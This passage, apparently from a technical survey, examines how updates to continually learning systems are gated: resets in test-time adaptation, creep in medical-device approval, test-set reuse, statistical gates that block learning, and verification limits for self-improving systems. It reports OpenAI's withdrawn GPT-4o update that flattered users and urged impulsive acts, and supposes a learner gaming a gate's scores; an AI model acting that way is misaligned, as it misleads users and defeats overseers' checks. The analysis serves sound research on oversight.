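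Restoring only part of the model mattered at least as much as the timing. A full reset at ASR's chosen times gave 35.4%, while always restoring the last half of the layers gave 37.9%. A designer could therefore drop the formula for r and lose little. In the fairest test, which compared only the reset rules, ASR scored 37.3%, RDumb 34.5% and no reset 33.9%.

The full method takes 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID. It also failed completely with ViT-Tiny, a much smaller network, on which ROID scored 0.1% on CCC-Hard whether it used ASR, RDumb or no reset.

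### When the original model is unreliable

A reset assumes that the original model is worth going back to. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) questions this assumption, since an original model that classifies 1.3% of pictures correctly is a poor guide. Its method, RMemSafe, builds on ROID and weakens the pull towards the original model when that model is uncertain. It computes

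R = 1 − H/log K

where H is the entropy of the original model's predictions and K is the number of classes. R is 1 when the original model is certain and 0 when it gives every class the same probability.

The method multiplies a penalty on the distance from the original parameters, λ‖θ − θ⁰‖², by R, so R scales down the pull towards those parameters. The study describes ROID's pull as such a penalty, while Lim and colleagues describe it as averaging the current and original weights. The two are equivalent for plain gradient steps, because a step with learning rate η on the penalty moves each parameter a fraction 2ηλ of the way back to its original value. In a recorded run on CCC-Hard, R averaged 0.26 for ResNet-50, so about a quarter of the configured pull remained.

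With ASR added, RMemSafe lowered ResNet-50's average error on CCC by 1.05 points compared with ROID and ASR. Weakening the pull contributed little to this gain. When the researchers added the components one at a time, the parts that R controls accounted for only about 0.04 points. Most of the gain came from combining the model's scores for each picture and its mirror image, which doesn't depend on the original model.

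Another experiment deliberately damaged the original model, a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories, by adding random noise to its weights. As the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 75% to 10%, RMemSafe's advantage over ROID with ASR grew from 0.2 to 1.2 points. This fits the idea that weakening the pull helps, but R fell only from about 0.84 to 0.78. The experiment also compared whole methods, so other differences between them may explain part of the change.

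#### A benchmark where resets did harm

The study also ran CCC-Hard with ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a picture as a grid of small patches. Every method with resets did worse than plain ROID. The table compares this result with others from both studies. The rows with 50,000 pictures come from *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, and the rest come from Lim and colleagues. The last four columns give accuracy in per cent.

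| Benchmark | Model | Pictures per stream | Unadapted | ROID | ROID + RDumb | ROID + ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC-Easy | ResNet-50 | 7.5 million | 33.9 | 49.9 | 49.7 | 51.4 |
| CCC-Medium | ResNet-50 | 7.5 million | 16.9 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| CCC-Hard | ResNet-50 | 7.5 million | 1.3 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| CCC-Hard | ViT-B/16 | 7.5 million | 14.8 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 28.1 |
| Four alterations, repeated 20 times | ResNet-50 | 400,000 | 3.1 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 41.6 |
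| CCC-Hard | ResNet-50 | 50,000 | 1.3 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 15.4 |
| CCC-Hard | ViT-B/16 | 50,000 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 16.0 |

The two results for ViT-B/16 on CCC-Hard contradict each other. ASR nearly doubled ROID's accuracy in Lim and colleagues' streams but cut it by a third in the shorter ones. Stream length probably explains much of the difference. ROID's accuracy on the nine long streams ranged from 1.0% to 25.8%, so it had evidently collapsed on some of them, and resets prevented that. A shorter stream leaves less time for a collapse, so resets help less but still do some harm. The studies also used different copies of the data and may have used different settings for ASR.

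The evidence against resets in general is weaker than the ranking suggests. RDumb lost 0.5 points with very few resets, if any. A stream of 50,000 pictures makes 782 batches of 64, and RDumb resets only every 1,000 batches, although one recorded run has 3,128 batches, enough for three resets. Two of the other methods combine ASR with a different learner, and the study did not test those learners without resets. RMemSafe with ASR was 7.2 points worse than ROID, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.052) because there were only nine streams and their difficulty varied widely.

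The large losses all involve ASR, and an unreliable original model does not fully explain them. ASR helped ResNet-50, even though its original model is far worse than ViT-B/16's. On some ViT-B/16 streams the error reached about 98%, well above the unadapted model's average of 87%, so a full reset would be expected to lower it. Restored late layers may work badly with early layers that have kept their adapted values, but the study does not identify the cause.

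In a further test, RMemSafe skipped any ASR reset when a running average of R was below a set threshold. Raising this threshold from 0.20 to 0.40 lowered the error on CCC-Hard from 83.7% to 76.4% and left the error on the easier levels almost unchanged. But the same method with no resets also had an error of 76.4%, so the best threshold was no better than turning ASR off. The researchers also chose this threshold by scoring the results against the correct labels, which an operator of a live system would not have.

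### Timing a reset without labels

Whether a reset helps depends on how poor the current model is and how good the original would be on the pictures now arriving. ASR's trigger estimates only the current model's condition, R estimates only the original's, and neither measures accuracy. A batch that really contains many huskies raises C just as a collapse does, although ASR still improved on ROID in tests with uneven mixes of classes. An original model that gives 99% probability to a wrong class and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others still has an R of 0.98.

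The RMemSafe paper tests the effect of confident errors by shuffling the original model's class labels, which makes the model wrong but no less certain. In this test, RMemSafe's average error was 1.1 points higher than that of ROID with ASR when both used ViT-B/16, and about equal when both used ResNet-50.

Fixed timers need no such estimate, but their interval has to suit the stream. When Lim and colleagues randomly varied how long each alteration lasted on CCC-Hard, adding RDumb to ROID lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adding ASR raised it to 21.6%. ASR also needed tuning, which they did on 5% of one CCC-Hard stream, and it needs several pictures at a time to measure how concentrated the predictions are. With one picture per batch, all the methods scored about 0.1%, so a system that receives single pictures has to collect a group before it adapts.

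### What altered photographs cannot show

The alterations in these benchmarks change how the pictures look but not which class they belong to, so a noisy picture of a wolf still counts as a wolf. The original model therefore remains a good classifier whenever the pictures become clear again. A spam filter's original state doesn't stay useful in this way, because both the spam and what a user counts as spam can change permanently.

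The original model also tends to become uncertain when it fails on these pictures, which a gate based on entropy can detect. Spammers who copy the wording of ordinary mail could make a filter confidently wrong, and the gate would then rate the filter as reliable.

The classifier's answers don't affect which pictures come next, whereas a robot's actions change what it observes. The benchmarks also weight every mistake equally, and average accuracy over millions of pictures would hide the harm from a temporary drop. After a harmful RDumb reset, the model took 214 batches, or about 13,700 pictures, to recover. A camera taking ten pictures a second would need roughly 23 minutes to produce that many.

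## Harmful changes that pass the gate

A gate can apply its rule correctly to every update and still let the system get much worse. Suppose a mail filter is 90% accurate, and its gate accepts any update that makes it at most half a percentage point less accurate than the current version. If each of the next twenty updates lowers accuracy by half a point, the gate accepts them all and the filter ends up at 80%, a gradual decline called creep. A harmful update can also pass because repeated testing has inflated its score, or because the test doesn't measure what got worse.

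### A reference that moves

Or's controller is vulnerable to creep because its reference is a moving average of accepted probe losses, which rises when the system's accepted losses rise. An accepted loss can exceed the average by at most the tolerance τ, and the average then moves a fraction r of the way towards that loss, so one update can raise the average by at most rτ.

With τ = 0.05 and r = 0.1, for example, the permitted loss can rise by 0.005 a step, or by 5 in 1,000 steps. A classifier that gives ten categories equal probability has a loss of only about 2.3, so a rise of 5 would leave the system much worse than one that had learned nothing. The proven limit on the decline grows by the full τ at every step, which is ten times faster.

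A system would decline this quickly only if something kept pushing its probe loss up, such as learning data that conflict with the probe set. A slower average reduces the danger. With r = 0.01, the permitted loss rises by at most 0.5 in 1,000 steps. But if the system's loss falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the average takes about 100 steps to fall most of the way, and during that time the gate would accept an update that undid much of the improvement.

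The usual remedy is for the gate to compare every candidate with the original version. The measured loss then can never exceed the original's by more than τ, however many updates the gate accepts.

A fixed reference protects only the original level of performance. If the mail filter improves from 90% to 96%, an update that takes it down to 89.5% still passes. Comparing each candidate with both the original and the incumbent blocks that drop, but thirteen updates that each lose half a point would still bring the filter to 89.5%. The comparison with the original also needs more test examples as the system changes. The original and the twentieth version disagree on more examples than two neighbouring versions do, so a paired test needs a larger sample to measure a difference of the same size.

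### Approval policies for medical software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, compare six rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. They take the idea of creep, a gradual fall in standards, from drug trials. A trial may only have to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin, so the standard can fall a little with each approval if each new drug is compared with the last one approved.

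In their model, a manufacturer may propose any change, good or bad, and may use all earlier data and decisions to design it. New patients with known diagnoses arrive in each period. The gate tests each change only on patients who arrived after the manufacturer proposed it, because the manufacturer may have used data from all earlier patients to design it.

The simulations measure the software's *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises.

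This standard lets the manufacturer trade sensitivity against specificity. Suppose both start at 90%. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25, which leaves both at 88.75%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after two the software is worse than the original on both measures. If the updates keep alternating in this way, both measures fall to 77.5% after twenty updates.

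The six policies are:

| Policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Blind | Approve every update |
| Fixed | Keep the original version |
| Reset | Test each candidate against the current version, at level 0.05 |
| Baseline | Test each candidate against the original version, at level 0.05 |
| BAC | Test against every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals |
| BABR | Run the same tests, but relax the limit when the software clearly improves |

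#### How the two controlled policies work

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval counts as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved earlier, so the count includes creep. The gate tests a candidate against the earlier versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It can use the same error level for every test, because a bad candidate is approved only if it passes at least one test that it should fail, and the probability of that is at most the error level.

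A candidate may wait several periods while evidence accumulates. Another waiting candidate could be approved in that time, so the gate also tests each candidate against the others still waiting.

To limit errors over time, the gate keeps the sum of the levels it has used recently below a total α. In most of the simulations, α is 0.2 and "recently" means the last 15 periods, so the policy allows on average at most about one bad approval every 75 periods. A test's share of α becomes available again once the test falls outside this window. If the window covered the software's whole life, the gate could never reuse those shares, and later updates would have little chance of approval.

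BABR stands for "bad approval and benchmark ratios". The gate declares a version a *benchmark* if a further test finds it better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for getting worse on either measure. The policy then limits

expected bad approvals / (1 + expected new benchmarks)

within the window. With a limit of 0.2, the levels can add up to 0.2 when there is no new benchmark, 0.4 when there is one and 0.6 when there are two. A similar ratio limits false benchmarks. The formula counts benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could otherwise earn a larger budget by switching back and forth between two versions, each an acceptable replacement for the other.

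#### What happened in the simulations

The first simulation used the sequence of trades described above. Under Reset, both sensitivity and specificity ended significantly below their original values. BAC and BABR controlled creep.

In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. Baseline did about as badly as approving everything, because the software was by then so much better than the original that declining versions could still pass. Reset gave the highest average performance because it required less evidence than the controlled policies. Reset failed in the first simulation and Baseline failed in the second, so neither simple rule is safe in general.

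The other simulations tested how much useful learning the policies blocked, and whether they coped with change:

- **Retraining on more data.** The manufacturer repeatedly retrained a simple model as patients accumulated. Blind improved fastest, but all the policies except Fixed gave similar average performance. A gate that missed several small improvements could approve a later version that contained them all.
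- **Large improvements.** Each candidate was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The controlled policies were slower, and BABR's final version was on average 4 points worse than Reset's, equivalent to one missed update. BABR did better than BAC because frequent benchmarks enlarged its budget.
- **Changes over time.** The candidates were worse on average, but all versions' performance rose and fell. BAC and BABR still controlled errors when the order of the versions stayed the same. They did poorly when the order kept changing, because a bad update could look better during the test.

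Feng and colleagues designed the first two simulations to provoke errors, so these show that creep can happen but not how often it would happen in practice. The controlled policies also need a steady supply of new patients with confirmed diagnoses. One of the paper's examples is a blood test for early cancer, whose developer checks each result against diagnoses made within the following 30 months. Testing an update on new patients could therefore take years, and the blood test's results may change how doctors treat and diagnose them.

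Even under favourable conditions, the policies can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

### What US regulators ask for

The FDA's current guidance on predetermined change control plans, dated August 2025, recommends that a plan include the planned changes, the protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. A manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it. According to the December 2024 edition, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could have it seized.

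To address cumulative change, the 2024 edition recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the latest version. It also recommends that the manufacturer assess how the planned changes affect one another and what they would do together. Comparing with the original makes a long series of small losses easier to notice. But a device that has improved could still slowly return to its original level, because neither comparison uses the best version in between.

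The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria and statistical tests, and the agency reviews them, so the strength of the protection depends on the individual plan. The edition suggests setting clear limits on how far automatic updates may go.

An update that fails its tests should not go into use. However, the manufacturer may test it again if an investigation finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Retesting makes sense after an equipment fault, but it also gives a poor update another chance to pass.

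Federal law also prevents one way that changes could accumulate from one product to the next. Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

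### Scores inflated by luck and reuse

A candidate can look better than it is simply because the learner tried many. Suppose a learner produces 100 candidates, all exactly 80% accurate, and the gate scores each on its own set of 1,000 examples. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

or about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner appears to be about 83% accurate. On new examples it would again score about 80%, which is why a gate needs a separate confirmation test.

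Scoring all the candidates on the same 1,000 examples reduces this effect. If each candidate differs from the incumbent on 40 examples, and the differences are random and unrelated, the best will appear about 1.6 points better than the incumbent. But if the gate keeps using these examples, later candidates inherit the changes that scored well by chance, and the bias can grow.

In the worst case, the learner discovers the test answers. Suppose a spam test contains 1,000 emails, of which 400 are so ambiguous that any filter can only guess. The current filter gets all 600 clear emails and half of the ambiguous ones right, for a score of 80%. The learner proposes changes that each flip the filter's answer on one ambiguous test email, and the gate accepts a change whenever the score rises.

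The learner can infer the correct answer for one test email from each decision. After 400 proposals the filter scores 100% on the test, although it is still only 80% accurate on new mail. This happens even though the learner never sees the test labels.

#### Limiting what the scores reveal

The simplest protection is to use fresh examples for every decision, as Feng and colleagues do. When fresh examples are scarce, the gate can give the learner less information about each test.

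Dwork and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2015, called the *reusable holdout*. It uses a training set, which the learner can examine freely, and a hidden set. For each candidate, the method compares the scores on the two sets:

1. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which tells the learner very little about the hidden set.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with some random noise added.

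The threshold is also noisy, so the learner cannot work out exactly where it lies. Each use of the hidden score takes up part of a fixed budget, and once the budget is gone, the operator needs new examples. In one of the researchers' experiments, the labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Ordinary reuse of the test set produced a classifier that appeared to be more than 60% accurate, while the reusable holdout avoided this error.

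Blum and Hardt's *Ladder*, from the same year, is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the spam example, a margin of one percentage point would hide the effect of changing a single answer. The learner could still change 20 ambiguous answers at once, but this would raise the number of correct answers by the required ten out of 1,000 only about 2% of the time.

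Methods like these can't test every kind of update. Feng and colleagues point out that an old test set can't be used to evaluate a candidate that needs a measurement nobody took when the data were collected. For instance, if a new version of a diagnostic program uses an extra blood test, the old patients' records may not contain the result.

Testing every update on fresh data is often impractical too. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a research project with the University of California, San Francisco, that began in December 2020. One of the project's aims is to develop a way to approve frequent or minor updates using a single central set of test data.

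#### How large the problem is in practice

Studies of ordinary machine-learning research have found less overfitting to test sets than these examples might suggest. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on part of the test data. They compared those scores with results on the hidden remainder and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

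The same year, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. But models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test sets, the later and higher-scoring models should have lost much of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

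These results are reassuring about people who submit whole models and usually want them to do well on new data. They are weaker evidence about a live learner that gets a verdict on every update. The learner can make far more attempts, and if it is rewarded for passing the gate, it may find changes that raise the score without improving anything else.

### An update that users liked

A gate can also fail because its tests measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this failure in the GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

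The update shows why testing changes separately is not enough. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback and of the model's memory of earlier chats. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gives no measurements of how much each change contributed.

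#### Which signals approved it, and which warned

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It then ran an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on live users, and the small number of users who were given the model seemed to like it.

The warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' impressions and released the update.

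The A/B test was also a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the test. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely but still missed the harm. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

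#### Withdrawal and changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It monitored users' reactions over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, engineers changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

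Changing the instructions quickly was useful because fully rolling back a large service takes time. But the update was still in use for several days, and the evidence that led to its withdrawal came from the people it affected.

OpenAI then announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
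- The tests before release will include sycophancy.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Testers' impressions will carry more weight in the final decision.
- Announcements of updates, including small ones, will explain known limitations.

These changes add ways for the gate to catch harm that nobody yet knows how to measure. They will probably also delay some good updates, because a tester may dislike a change in tone that turns out to be harmless. A new sycophancy test checks for a fault OpenAI now knows about, but the next fault may again have no test.

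### Averages that hide losses

An overall score can also rise while the system gets worse at its most important task. One of Feng and colleagues' examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 89%. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 scans show a blockage, and that an update lowers sensitivity to 77% but raises specificity to 91%:

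| | Current version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Blockages missed | 13 | 23 |
| False alarms | 99 | 81 |
| Scans classified correctly | 888 | 896 |

The update raises overall accuracy from 88.8% to 89.6%, so it would count as an improvement under a gate that measures only accuracy. But the software would miss ten more blockages in every 1,000 scans. A separate limit on sensitivity, such as the 5-point margin in the simulations, would block the update if there were enough evidence.

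The same can happen to a group of users or a type of task. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests, which relied on combined measures, had not shown the model's behaviour in enough detail. It also said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Agreeable answers may do little harm when someone wants a recipe but much more when someone is in distress, and an average over all conversations mixes the two cases.

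Feng and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of accuracy for each important group. Requiring an update to pass every group's test does not make false acceptance more likely, because a harmful update still has to pass the test for the group it harms. However, it is hard to get enough evidence about small groups. A group that makes up 5% of a 1,000-email test has only 50 emails. If the old and new filters disagree on 4% of those, only two emails help to tell the filters apart.

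Testing more groups also gives a good update more chances to fail. If an update has an independent 90% chance of passing each of 20 tests, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all. An operator may therefore have to set strict limits for a few groups where mistakes would be serious, and monitor the rest after release.

Someone who deliberately corrupts the learning data may exploit the same weakness, by causing harm only in cases that the gate does not test.

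## Gates that stop useful learning

A gate can block nearly every update by accident, either because it never collects enough evidence to approve one or because someone configured it badly. There are also theoretical limits on what any gate can achieve.

### How an unchanged policy fails the test

Suppose a robot's gate accepts an update only if test results show with 95% confidence that the success rate has fallen by no more than 2 percentage points. The gate runs the current and updated versions on 2,000 paired episodes, with the same starting conditions in each pair. A pair scores +1 if only the updated version succeeds, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail.

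A common way to turn the average score into a guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that scores stay within a known range. For scores between −1 and 1, the one-sided 95% margin for n pairs is

√(2 ln 20 / n)

With 2,000 pairs, the margin is about 0.055. If the update changed nothing, every pair scores 0, but this shows only that the success rate has fallen by no more than 5.5 points, so the gate rejects a policy identical to the one in use. Reducing the margin to 0.02 takes about 15,000 pairs. At one minute per episode, a robot running both versions would need three weeks to collect them.

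Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it allows for scores that swing between −1 and 1 all the time. If the two versions rarely disagree, the scores vary much less. For two equally good versions, a normal approximation gives these margins at 2,000 pairs:

| Share of pairs in which the versions disagree | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.026 |
| Any share, by Hoeffding's inequality | 0.055 |

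The approximation is rough in the first row, where only about 20 pairs differ, but counting disagreements is still better under an exact calculation. If the candidate did worse in more than 2% of pairs, the chance of it doing worse in none of 149 pairs would be below 5%. The gate can therefore approve an unchanged policy after 149 pairs instead of 15,000.

### A gate that runs out of evidence

*When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) measures how much learning this choice of test can block. In its simulation, a robot pushes an object a required distance with a single action. The robot starts with two of ten tasks, which differ in how easily the object moves. The other eight arrive one at a time, each with an opportunity to update.

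An update must raise the success rate on the new task by at least 5 points and lower it by no more than 5 on any earlier task. The total probability that the gate passes an update that fails this standard may be at most 5% over all updates. For the first update, the gate makes three comparisons, one for the new task and two for the old ones. A Hoeffding gate needs 4,229 pairs of episodes for each comparison, or 25,374 episodes in total, before it can pass an update that doesn't change performance on the old tasks. A gate that puts exact bounds on the numbers of wins and losses needs 117 pairs to pass an old task on which performance hasn't changed, though it may need more to confirm the gain on the new task.

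Ma and Wu gave several gates the same candidates in 32 runs with different random seeds, for a total of 256 decisions. At least one candidate met the standard in 233 of them. The third gate in the table, empirical Bernstein, bases its margin partly on how much the scores actually vary.

| Episodes allowed per decision | Accepted by Hoeffding | Accepted by empirical Bernstein | Accepted by exact paired test |
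|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 81 (31.6%) |
| 20,000 | 0 | 195 | 229 |

None of the accepted updates broke the standard.

The formulas behind the paired gate explain why it accepted only about a third of updates at 2,000 episodes. The episodes are divided among all protected tasks, and each accepted update adds a task, so each comparison gets fewer pairs. Each new test also gets a smaller share of the error budget, so it needs more pairs to pass. The same shrinking share reduced the statistical power of Statistical Gödel Machines, and Feng and colleagues avoided it by reusing old shares. At the first update, the gate has 333 pairs for each comparison and needs at least 117. At the fourth, it has 166 and needs 185. From then on, an update that leaves every old skill unchanged cannot pass, so the gate can accept at most three such updates out of eight, or 37.5%.

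#### Better learning without the gate

In a second experiment, each decision affected what the robot learned next. The limit was again 2,000 episodes per decision.

| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success | Success lost on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Train on the new task only, no gate | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
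| Replay, no gate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 points |

The Hoeffding gate used about 16,000 test episodes per run and did no better than never updating. The paired gate adopted 95 updates in total, just under three per run, and then stopped adopting them. It used nearly two thirds of its episodes on the five later decisions, when it had almost no chance of accepting an update.

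Replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training, did best without a gate. It failed to meet the standard in 15 of 256 updates, each time only because the gain on the new task was too small. Training on the new task alone failed to meet it in 255. A gate is therefore most useful when the learner tends to forget. Replay had already prevented forgetting here, so the paired gate blocked more than half of the possible progress without preventing any harm.

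#### Counting missed opportunities

Ma and Wu's missed-opportunity rate, shown in the table, is calculated only over rounds in which at least one candidate met the standard. A round is a miss if the system adopts none of those candidates. If four candidates meet the standard and the gate adopts one, the miss rate is zero. Counting every good candidate left out would give a misleading rate of 75%, because the system can adopt only one at a time.

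Calculating the rate requires knowing how good the refused candidates really were. Ma and Wu measured this by testing every candidate on 4,096 starting conditions per task. For the paired gate, this took about 1.3 million evaluations per run, more than 80 times as many as the gate used. An operator of a real robot could test only a sample of the refused updates and would have to report the rest as unknown.

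The rate also depends on each learner's earlier updates, which change the candidates it can propose later. As a result, training on the new task alone produced a good candidate in only 155 rounds, compared with 241 for replay. The comparison on identical candidates is therefore the fairer test of the gates.

#### What the pushing task leaves out

This setup suits the paired test unusually well. The robot always has the current task's identity, and one candidate in each round changes only the setting for the new task, so that candidate leaves old behaviour exactly the same. In a large neural network, tasks share most parameters, and an update may change many old outcomes at once. The paired test would then need more episodes, and replay might no longer prevent forgetting. Ma and Wu used no physical robot, camera images or large model, and their recorded evaluation took 51 seconds of computing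 in total.

If an engineer can prove that an update leaves behaviour on old tasks unchanged, as with the candidates that alter only one task's setting, the gate doesn't need to test those tasks. Such proofs would have removed most of the testing in this experiment, but it treated every policy as a black box.

Testing in a learned simulator would also save real episodes, but it can overestimate how often a change succeeds, as a second experiment by Ma and Wu shows. They fitted a simple model to small pushes and used it to search for the best larger push. Where the true response curved, the chosen push succeeded 40.8 percentage points more often in the model than in reality. Drawing new simulated trials for every attempt left the gap at 41.9 points, because the model was wrong. Where the response was linear, the gap was under one point. Simulated episodes can help choose a candidate, but the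 final test still needs real ones.

A fixed reference lets an improved system slip back to its original level. To counter this, the paired gate also changes its reference after each accepted update, adopting the new version for any old task on which the test has shown it to be at least as good. This uses no extra episodes, but it makes the gate stricter as the system improves. Ma and Wu did not measure the benefit, because the robot's performance on most tasks was already near perfect when it first learned them.

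### A safety check that stopped the robot

A mistake in a check's settings can also make it block everything. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found this in their own system in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. Its "shield" filters a simulated robot's actions, whichever version of the robot's skills is in use. The researchers injected unsafe commands into six tasks. On the five one-arm tasks, the shield removed between 98.2% and 100% of safety violations. On the sixth, which uses two arms, it removed only 34.9% because it monitored only one arm.

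With the shield on, the robot completed none of the six tasks. The researchers had set a forbidden zone 10 cm across, and the software added a margin of 8 cm on each side. The resulting 26 cm square lay in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. Whenever the monitored arm was inside the square, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros. This happened on 75% to 100% of steps, depending on the task, so the robot barely moved and had few chances to break the rules.

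The success rates are weak evidence of how much the shield interfered with the tasks. Four of the tasks used random, untrained policies, and only the two-arm task had any successes without the shield, in one of 50 episodes (2.0%). The discarded commands are much clearer evidence of the interference.

Qin and colleagues had overlooked it because their evaluation recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished the task. They recommend measuring both safety and task success and, before testing any attacks, checking that a known good movement can pass. An operator could test a gate on updates in the same way, by submitting an unchanged copy of the current version and an update already known to help. Submitting the unchanged copy would have immediately revealed the Hoeffding gate's problem.

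The study also tested a gate that compared the average reward of each candidate with that of the incumbent, over 30 episodes each, and rejected any candidate that scored more than 10% lower. The gate rejected all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately damaged, but this was almost certain to happen because the damage had reduced their reward by between 16% and 36%. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates. That rate was zero in two of the four runs, and 40% and 50% in the other two.

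The gate refused a fifth of ordinary updates. Nobody knows how many of those refusals were mistakes, since ordinary training can also make a policy worse. Without the gate, the damaged versions lowered the reward by 14.5% on average, and further training usually repaired the loss in about one round. In a simulator, accepting that loss may be better than refusing so many ordinary updates, but a physical robot could break something during that round.

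### A ceiling on accepted updates

More testing solves many of these problems if the operator can afford it. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what happens over a very long run if the evidence about each update never gets better. The paper, a preprint by a single author, sets two requirements:

- the total risk, δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …, must stay finite, where δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe update at step n;
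- the total TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … must grow without limit, where TPRₙ, the true positive rate, is the probability that it accepts a safe one.

Suppose the gate scores each update and accepts those above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for unsafe updates and 1 for safe ones. A threshold of 1.64 accepts 5% of unsafe updates and 26% of safe ones. Raising it to 3.09 cuts the share of unsafe updates accepted by a factor of 50, to 0.1%, but it also cuts the share of safe updates accepted to 1.8%, so the gate rejects nearly all of them.

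If the total risk over the whole run may be at most 1, the best plan is to divide it equally among the steps:

| Steps | Unsafe updates accepted at each step | Safe updates accepted at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

A run 10,000 times as long allows fewer than ten times as many accepted updates. The last column assumes that every proposal is safe, so the real total would be lower. Scrivens treats the accepted updates as improvements, but the calculation requires only that they be safe, so some might not improve anything.

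In an endless run, the position is worse. For a given amount of overlap between safe and unsafe updates, there are constants C and β, with β below 1, such that

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

From this, Scrivens proves that, under mild conditions on the overlap, the expected number of accepted safe updates stays finite if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. The error budget δ/[k(k + 1)], described earlier, shrinks this fast. With δ = 0.05 and the scores in this example, the gate would accept fewer than one safe update on average, however long it ran.

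The two requirements do not always conflict. Scrivens notes that a risk that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), has a finite total but may still allow unlimited acceptances. The finite ceilings in the table apply to that schedule too.

#### Where the ceiling stops applying

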